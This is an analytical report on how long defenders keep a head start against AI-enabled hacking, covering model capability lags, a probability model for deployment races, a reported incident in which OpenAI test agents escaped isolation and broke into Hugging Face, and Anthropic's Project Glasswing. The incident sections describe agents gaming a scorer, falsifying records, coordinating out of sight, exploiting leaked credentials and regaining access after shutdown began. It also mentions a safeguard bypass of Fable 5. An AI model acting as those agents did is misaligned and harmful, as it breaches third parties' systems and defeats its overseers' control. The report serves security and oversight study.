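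The leading developers' models are much closer to one another in capability than to open-weight models. On that October date, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google had released Argon to the public on October 13, and its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out six weeks earlier. A company that delays a release to give defenders more time may therefore gain them only weeks, unless its competitors also wait. The narrow gap also means that a frontier-level agent could escape from any of several companies, each with its own security.

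### Models that the public cannot use

All of these lags start when a closed model becomes available to outsiders, but its developer has it earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Mills reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Nobody has published a measurement of how many months earlier developers have their models.

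For open-weight models, the missing months matter less than one might expect, because defenders who wait for public access can't use them either. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and sells access from April, and someone publishes an open-weight equivalent in September. The full lead *L* is eight months. These defenders lose the first three (*A*), so their head start is five months, the same as the lag outsiders would measure. Early access could give defenders some of those three months.

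None of this helps if the rogue agent is the developer's own system. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) notes that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack identified an internal research model, IM1, as the attack's main driver. IM1 was never on sale, so Hugging Face could not have anticipated the attack from model release dates.

Even a known model can change before its next release. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A defender who planned around the earlier test results would have underestimated the later version.

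### Using the adaptation buffer

For misuse, the lag in hacking ability is one estimate of how long Toner's adaptation buffer lasts. Toner said frontier models stay private for "months or years" before open equivalents appear, and the measured lags are at the short end of that range. Running the same task then keeps getting cheaper. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Trying to block access forever would mean monitoring more and more people with ordinary equipment, and would still fail.

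Toner would therefore delay the spread a little and use the time to build defenses. Work on many of these can start as soon as the warning comes. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after a large attack, and stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner argued in 2025 that the warning had already come for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's tests showed that its models were close to being able to do this.

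The forecast has to be specific to be useful. A water company that learns current models can break into small, weakly defended networks has a reason to protect its remote logins now, whereas a general prediction that AI will get better at hacking gives it little to act on. AISI's ranges produce such specific findings, although the results on Zero Energy came less than eight months after those on The Last Ones.

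A buffer can also end early. Toner points out that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, so the buffer could end without a new release to mark the date. Toner is also pessimistic about several threats arriving within a few years, because the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all of them.

### The odds of finishing first

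Even when the average length of a buffer is known, a particular buffer can end early or late, and a deployment can also finish early or late. Commey's model accounts for this by calculating the probability that defenders get a real head start. In the model, a developer gives a new AI system to selected defenders and publishes the weights later. In the meantime, a capable adversary may get an equivalent system by theft, distillation or some other route. The defenders have a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the adversary gets the equivalent and before the weights are published.

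Let *m* be the rate at which a defender finishes deployment, *s* the rate at which the adversary acquires a substitute, and *w* the window before publication, with time in years. (This *w* is not the advance warning *W*.) A rate is one divided by the average time, so an average of three months gives *m* = 4. The chance that the deployment finishes first is:

*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*))

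The formula adds up, over every moment in the window, the chance that the defender finishes at that moment and the adversary hasn't finished yet. The first factor is the defender's chance of finishing before the adversary if the race has no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

If the lead averages six months, then *s* = 2. With no limit on *w*, the second factor is 1. A deployment that averages three months has *m* = 4 and succeeds with probability 4/(4 + 2), or 67 percent. One that averages five years has *m* = 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 2), or 9 percent.

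With an unlimited window, the chance of finishing deployment before the lead ends is the average lead divided by the sum of the average lead and the average deployment time. For the faster deployment, that is 6/(6 + 3), or about 67 percent. A 90 percent chance would require an average lead nine times as long as the average deployment time, which is 27 months for a three-month deployment and 45 years for a five-year deployment.

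Closing the window after six months lowers the odds slightly. Assumptions about how deployment times vary can matter much more, as the last column shows:

| Average deployment time | No limit on the window | Weights published after six months | No limit, and deployment always takes exactly this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| 1 year | 33% | 26% | 14% |
| 5 years | 9% | 6% | less than 0.01% |

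Commey's model overstates the chance that slow defenses succeed. It assumes that both sides have a constant chance of finishing in any given week, however long they have been working, so a program that takes five years on average has a small chance of finishing in its first month. Real programs have steps that nobody can skip, such as testing and installation. If the program always takes five years while the adversary's time still varies around an average of six months, the program's chance of success falls from 9 percent to almost nothing.

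The value *s* = 2 is also an illustration. Commey stresses that the lag between release dates does not measure how long a particular adversary needs to catch up. A state might steal the weights within a week, while a small gang might need a year to find enough chips after an open release. When an adversary has several independent routes, their rates add. If the average wait is six months for an open-weight release and two years for a theft, the combined rate is 2.5 per year and the average lead falls to 4.8 months.

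The model also treats attackers and defenders as independent, although one event can affect both. A well-publicized break-in, for example, can push defenders to hurry and show other attackers what is possible. The model leaves out failed repairs and leaks from the defenders who get early access. It treats access as all or nothing, although a partly capable substitute may be enough for some attacks.

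Withholding a model can give capable adversaries a head start over ordinary defenders. In Commey's illustrative baseline, capable adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model in about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders in about 1.43. Withholding the model would therefore delay a town water utility longer than it would delay a foreign intelligence service. Commey does not conclude that developers should always publish, because publication also helps less capable attackers and cannot be undone. But giving a few large companies early access helps the utility only if their work reaches it.

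The most important omission from the odds is coverage, meaning how many defenders the program reaches. The formula describes one representative deployment. Commey's wider model includes coverage as a separate number, but that number does not affect the chance of finishing first.

Suppose a hundred hospitals install a defense independently, and each takes three months on average. On the model's assumptions, about 86 will have finished after six months, and 99 after about fourteen months. If the adversary's lead time again averages six months, the chance that all hundred finish first is about 9 percent, the same as for a single deployment that averages five years.

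Better estimates would need records of how long real defenders take to get from access to working protection. Commey lists this delay among the quantities nobody has measured yet.

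## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

The attack on Hugging Face is a rare case in which both the victim and the AI developer published detailed timelines. The timelines show how quickly frontier agents can move through real systems and how long people took to notice and stop them.

### From a hacking test to a real attack

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a given flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on the internal model IM1, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

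Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions through a shared service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

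In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as a search for test solutions, but METR found that most agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face. AI tools reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flags, so they could have passed with the ones they already had.

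On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents combined these with flaws that Hugging Face did not know about and began running commands on its servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models or datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

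### How long the response took

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in an earlier training run reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of the activity. |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents misusing the software service. They let the test continue. |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service and closes the known routes. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet by a new route. |
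| July 11 | Agents extract Hugging Face's internal credentials and run commands on its servers. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems sets off an alert, and staff start to stop the test. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack. |

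The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system for sorting security alerts first flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody acted on the first warnings soon enough.

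Hugging Face did not cause most of the decline in the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why. The remaining agents were still copying source code early the next day, so Hugging Face's decision to cut off access still mattered.

OpenAI noticed its agents' role in the attack eight days after they first extracted Hugging Face's credentials. Before then, on July 17, it had contacted Hugging Face about the disclosed attack, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

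Staff began stopping the test within about five and a half hours of the alert on July 19, but the full cleanup took longer. That same day, agents running a different internal model had used digital keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down everything running on the IM1 family, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

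### Which defenses were missing

OpenAI already had several of the defenses it needed, but had not applied them to this test. For example, it used AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its late-August monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after the attack to recognize this kind of behavior. Staff also might not have acted on an alert, since those on call on June 27 had decided that the test could continue.

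Isolation, by contrast, failed because the agents found a new weakness faster than OpenAI could look for the remaining ones. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about on July 5 and 6 and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on July 8. This is the maintenance problem on a very short timescale. Willison (2026) noted on July 28, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, that the maker of the software service had released a version whose notes credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Other companies that use the service still had to install that version. OpenAI had not installed every fix on its own machines either, and on July 19 its agents exploited a publicly known flaw on one of them.

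OpenAI could probably have had reasoning monitors running before the breach if it had responded to the first signs in May as urgently as it did in July, though the dates allow only a rough estimate. The agents first reached the internet 46 days before the breach. By August 26, 37 days after connecting its agents to the attack, OpenAI required the monitors for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff were also expected to pause any activity that set off an alert of the highest severity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. But responding that urgently in May would have been a lot to ask on the basis of a few odd observations, because the later response involved pausing some training and moving staff from other work.

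Stopping the test would have been much easier. OpenAI had two weeks to do so after the June 27 alert, and blocking the test completely in July took it about a day. Better isolation takes longer. OpenAI was still building it in late August, and its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold.

### No lead for the victim

The lag of open-weight models behind frontier models did not protect Hugging Face, because the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's own frontier models, with reduced safeguards. The lag even put Hugging Face at a disadvantage when it analyzed the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a weaker open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

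OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted defenders only after the attack, and it never offered IM1 to anyone outside the company. The lead *L* was zero and the wait *A* had no end, so Hugging Face had no defensive head start. Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a capable model on their own hardware before they need it. Most large companies could do this within months, but they would still have a weaker model than the agents have.

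The only useful time left was the advance warning *W*, which only OpenAI had. Its investigation later found that agents in another project had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. If OpenAI had understood this at the time and told Hugging Face, the company could have searched for and revoked leaked credentials, which doesn't require a frontier model. Its software would still have had unknown flaws, but the agents would have had a harder time reaching them. A rule that developers must promptly report such near misses could give outsiders some of the same warning. The rule would not have been enough here, because the OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 outage had not understood what the agents were doing.

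Other developers' models could also be the source of such an attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic has reported agents escaping isolation to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability soon. If their lag of four to seven months in hacking ability held, they would do so between November 2026 and February 2027, counting from the attack.

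### Limits of the evidence

The test made misbehavior unusually likely. The agents were assigned hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and some agents could reason for far longer than models available to OpenAI's customers can. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in everyday use would do something similar.

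The agents' narrow motive probably limited the damage. An agent that wanted to cause harm could have used the same access to do far more damage. Most of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and over 90 percent of those METR tracked through its main phase joined anyway. But some held back from particular actions. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked its peers whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and they said no.

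A hostile agent might also have been harder to notice. These agents sent so much traffic that they crashed one of OpenAI's services, and they openly discussed their plans in their written reasoning. They tried to falsify records, but in the cases METR saw, they did so to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI took eight days to notice these agents, and a developer could take longer to notice one that tries to hide from it.

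Neither METR nor OpenAI describes any attempt by the agents to gain lasting independence, such as copying a model's weights to outside computers or continuing to run after the test. Some agents agreed to end their own runs early because doing so could give the others information about the scorer. OpenAI could stop the agents once it decided to, so the response times do not show how long it would take to regain control of an agent that resists.

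METR's evidence also has gaps. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze about 1,300 very long records. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so most of the dates for that response, and the estimate of what better monitoring would have achieved, rest on OpenAI's own account. The main dates of the intrusion are better supported, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack separately and METR's records also show that Hugging Face cut off access on July 13.

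### A warning shot or a foreseeable failure

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" that shows what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, agrees that it was a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins describes OpenAI's initial announcement as primarily public relations and secondarily an admission of fault. That may be a fair criticism of the announcement's tone, but Hugging Face had detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI said anything.

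Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concludes that every defender needs broad access to AI. Such access would have helped with the blocked analysis. But if defenders get it as downloadable weights, attackers get the same model the same day, so the head start is again zero.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants the court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues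 OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry.

OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

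The disagreement matters for head starts because a foreseeable attack leaves time to prepare. If California is right, OpenAI had about six weeks of warning and failed to use it. If the attack was unforeseeable, other developers may get no warning of the next one. The published dates support California on this point, and OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have led to a faster response. The court will have to decide separately whether the company broke the law.

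## Project Glasswing: giving defenders a capable model first

Hugging Face had no head start because OpenAI kept the attacking model to itself. Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried to give defenders one. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, about 50 organizations could use it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

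Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a trial of a defense-first strategy. Anthropic publishes how many flaws its models find and how many of those programmers fix, and a researcher in London has compared companies with and without the model.

### Who got the model, and when

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work without help. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model then reads the code, picks out places where the program might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit, which used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

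Government testers found that the model was well ahead of its rivals. Mosk cites AISI's finding that it solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. On ExploitBench, which measures how many attack goals a model achieves against real flaws, CAISI gave it 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. The gap was smaller on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the test's 898 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so for 120. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, though with limits on its use for hacking.

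Anthropic gave the model first to organizations whose software many others depend on. The named launch partners, besides Anthropic, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks; about 40 others were not named. A few dozen partners can in principle protect many users, since Microsoft, for example, can offer a fix to every Windows user at once. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks by the launch, so their head start began in March.

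On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. The wait for access, *A*, was at least two months longer for all of these organizations than for the launch partners, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

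A week later, Anthropic offered the partners an improved model, Mythos 5, at less than half the price. It also released a version of it to the public as Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the first Mythos-class model for general use. But Fable 5's safeguards withhold the cybersecurity ability that made Mythos famous, passing cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

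### An interruption in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available for only three days at first. On June 12, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

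The government had learned of a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also stops harmless coding requests more often.

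Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview in the meantime. But the episode showed that a government can end a head start within hours if it depends on one company's servers, while a rogue agent running on stolen or downloaded weights could keep operating despite such an order.

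Since October, Glasswing has been expanding into a broader program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access to models, up to Mythos 5.1, for security teams that pass its checks. Existing Glasswing members will move to the level called Specialized Access, according to a note on Glasswing's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's generally available models still block most security work.

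Two days after that change, Anthropic (2026) announced a "Cyber Mission" that sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and offers free scans to open-source projects. Anthropic said Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, but conceded that the program had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### From discovery to repair

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that let an attacker forge security certificates and so run a fake bank website that looks genuine to visitors. The developers have since released a patch.

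After the model lists a flaw like this as a candidate, one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report to the project's *maintainers*, the programmers, often volunteers, who look after the code. The maintainers design and release a patch, which the makers and owners of the affected devices then have to install.

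Some reports skip the outside check and go straight to the maintainers. In May, Anthropic (2026) described all 1,129 of these direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request. By November there were 3,225, and Anthropic mentioned requests as only one of the reasons for sending them. Its public dashboard for open-source software gives these totals, covering flaws of every severity:

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
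|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patch released | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | no count | no count |

The two most quoted figures from May are the 1,596 "disclosed" flaws and the 97 patched ones. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, copied both from the dashboard the day after they appeared and noted that "disclosed" here means reported privately to the maintainers, not published.

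A second set of May figures, from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, covers only flaws that seemed to be of high or critical severity. The model had found 6,202 of these. Reviewers had checked 1,752 and found 1,587 to be real, but confirmed the high or critical rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Because there are two sets of figures, some accounts give 75 patches and others 97.

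The slow stages all depend on people. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about 3. Reported flaws without a known patch therefore tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken, some describe bugs that a project has good reason to leave unfixed, and some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. The later counts also include flaws found by other Claude models. But nobody has yet looked at tens of thousands of candidate flaws.

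In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches: it didn't know about some that were released without an announcement, maintainers were overloaded, and it was still early. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, and most of the 90-day periods had not ended. The third explanation no longer holds. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by May 22, fewer than 40 percent of those flaws would have been patched after more than five months.

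Anthropic also reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is much faster than the backlog suggests, presumably because the average covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The flaws still in the queue may be the hardest. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's programs and proposes repairs, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times the open-source total at the time. Their programmers were paid to do the work and didn't have to wait for an outside maintainer to answer a report. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that much of the delay in open-source software comes from a shortage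 of maintainers' time, so funding could shorten it.

The dashboard doesn't track what happens after a patch is released, and Anthropic warns there that patches may not be widely installed. For wolfSSL, protection depends on every manufacturer that built the library into a product adopting the patch, and then on every owner installing it. Many users install patches late or never. Partly for this reason, Anthropic also recommends precautions that don't depend on any particular patch, such as a second login check and good records of network activity.

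### Did the partners' software get safer?

The dashboard covers open-source projects but not what the large companies found in their own products. Mosk's study fills some of this gap. It examines whether the public records that companies file when they disclose a vulnerability changed for 13 companies that had Mythos Preview: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

Disclosures could have risen in 2026 for many reasons, so Mosk needed a comparison group of companies that could not get the model. Anthropic bars firms under Chinese or Russian control from using its products. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Adding nine Russian firms makes almost no difference, because they disclosed only ten flaws all year. The study compares how fast disclosures grew between October 2025 and September 2026 at firms with and without the model. If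 disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the difference measures the effect of having Mythos Preview.

The partners' disclosures grew by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per company each month. Disclosures of flaws that could do unusually serious damage grew by about 150 percent. The increase also included flaws that a tester can recognize only by understanding what the program is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check. These are harder for AI systems to find than simple memory errors.

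Early access probably explains a good part of the growth in the partners' disclosures, but other AI tools and the publicity around Mythos may have contributed. The partners' disclosures rose by only about 40 percent relative to those of 26 large firms outside China, although that comparison ends in May and some of those firms may have joined the program after that. Flaws found by the partners' own teams rose from about 4 a month per company to 32, but that rise accounts for only a third of the overall increase, or two fifths on a broader count. Outside researchers, who didn't have Mythos Preview, also reported about three times as many flaws in the partners' software.

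The partners were no slower to release fixes than before. Mosk measured how long each company took to release a fix for flaws reported by an independent program, the Zero Day Initiative, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Groups that distribute the Linux operating system also passed on fixes for the partners' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day.

The study counts only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed, so its finding may not contradict the backlog in open-source software. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities and had not yet disclosed most of them. Together, the 13 companies in the study disclosed only about 470 extra flaws a month. Mosk accepts that a shortage of people to fix flaws could be holding back the rest.

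Mosk found that the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds after the launch, from 1.4 percent. Most of the drop came from *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that attackers were already using when they became public. But the number of the partners' flaws exploited within three months of disclosure was about 6.5 a month both before and after the launch.

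The share fell because the total grew. Suppose companies disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6. If the companies then disclose 800 and attackers still exploit 6, the share has halved, but customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk calls the fall suggestive, not established. The fall is still mildly good news, because publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look, and there is no sign that they used the extra information. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used last summer before the program began, so fewer may appear later.

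The study has no data on whether users installed the patches. It can show that Microsoft or Cisco fixed more flaws, but not that a hospital running their products became harder to break into. Required time includes installation, so neither Mosk's data nor Anthropic's dashboard measures all of it.

The program did have the welcome side effect of shifting experienced outside researchers toward other companies' software. Mosk followed about 7,200 of these researchers, many of whom earn rewards for finding flaws in other people's software. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the partners' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Few stopped looking for flaws. As a result, some software that Mythos Preview never scanned may have become safer.

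### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the May update. He called the program a fantastic public relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He also considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. One reader replied that without those details, Schneier could not know that Mythos was no better than other models.

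The government tests contradict him on exploiting flaws, but he has more of a point about finding them, which is a different skill. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and in its June tests several weaker models found everything in the Amazon report. Still, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's advantage is probably in finding subtle flaws and proving that they are dangerous, while cheaper models can find the obvious ones.

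VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, has tried to check Anthropic's claims against public records. Shortly after the launch, it found only one published vulnerability explicitly credited to Glasswing. In June, it noted that Anthropic claimed 88 public security advisories, but that Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws listed only 27 as fixed. Nearly five months into the program, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) still found a gap, with 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on Anthropic's dashboard.

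Garrity also questions how good the findings are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, but maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. The ledger contained 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, more than the number fixed. For curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, five findings from Mythos yielded one real vulnerability. In 18 cases, the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

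Some of this has an innocent explanation. Anthropic keeps the details of each flaw secret until its disclosure period ends, so some findings take time to appear. It updated the ledger only occasionally, and its "true positive" rate counts any real bug, including one that the maintainer sees no reason to fix. The public record had also grown by November, when the dashboard listed 230 entries in the international catalog of vulnerabilities. The published ones included a critical flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and two serious ones in the Linux kernel. Garrity agrees that AI is very useful for finding flaws. But the inflated severity ratings are a practical problem, because an overworked maintainer who trusts them will fix the wrong things first.

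### Should more defenders have had it?

A different objection is that Anthropic gave the model to too few people. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restricting access slows defenders down. Anthropic's own figures give this some support. In June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organizations had them at the time. Hugging Face's trouble analyzing the July attack without special access also supports Saxe's argument.

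Anthropic replied that it could not yet release the model safely. It wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and that releasing such a model without them would soon make it cheap and easy for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. By June, it was confident enough to release Fable 5, but it blocked the model from doing most security work.

The backlog also weakens Saxe's case, at least for open-source software. If maintainers can't keep up with reports from one company, giving the model to ten thousand more bug hunters would mostly lengthen the queue. His case is stronger for organizations that maintain their own code. A bank or hospital group that does so can find a flaw and fix it the same week, so waiting for access delays its repairs. By this reasoning, the best people to add were those who could also fix the flaws they found, and the June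 expansion did favor organizations that maintain widely used software.

The program also left out whole countries. Chinese companies make many of the world's cheap routers and cameras, and criminals already exploit flaws in them to build large networks of hijacked devices. A rogue agent could use the same devices to hide or to attack anyone, including Glasswing's partners. Anthropic had reasons for its ban unrelated to software repair, but it leaves a gap in coverage that better American software cannot close.

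OpenAI similarly reserves GPT-6 Cyber for approved defenders, while the GPT-6 models that anyone can use have safeguards against hacking. Anthropic at first gave the public no version of Mythos, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with hacking restrictions and offered a less restricted version to security professionals it had vetted. Since June, both companies have offered a limited model to everyone and a more capable one to people they trust.

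This arrangement lets ordinary users benefit from the model's other abilities, but it depends heavily on how well the safeguards resist tricks and how quickly defenders can get approval. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model impossible to trick. Fast approval matters most to a small organization that learns it needs help only after an attack has begun.

### Seven to ten months, then eighteen

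In June 2026, Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, reportedly estimated that open-weight models would catch up in 7 to 10 months and that about 18 difficult months would follow. On that estimate, the models would catch up between January and April 2027, and the difficult period would end between July and October 2028. When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it similarly expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

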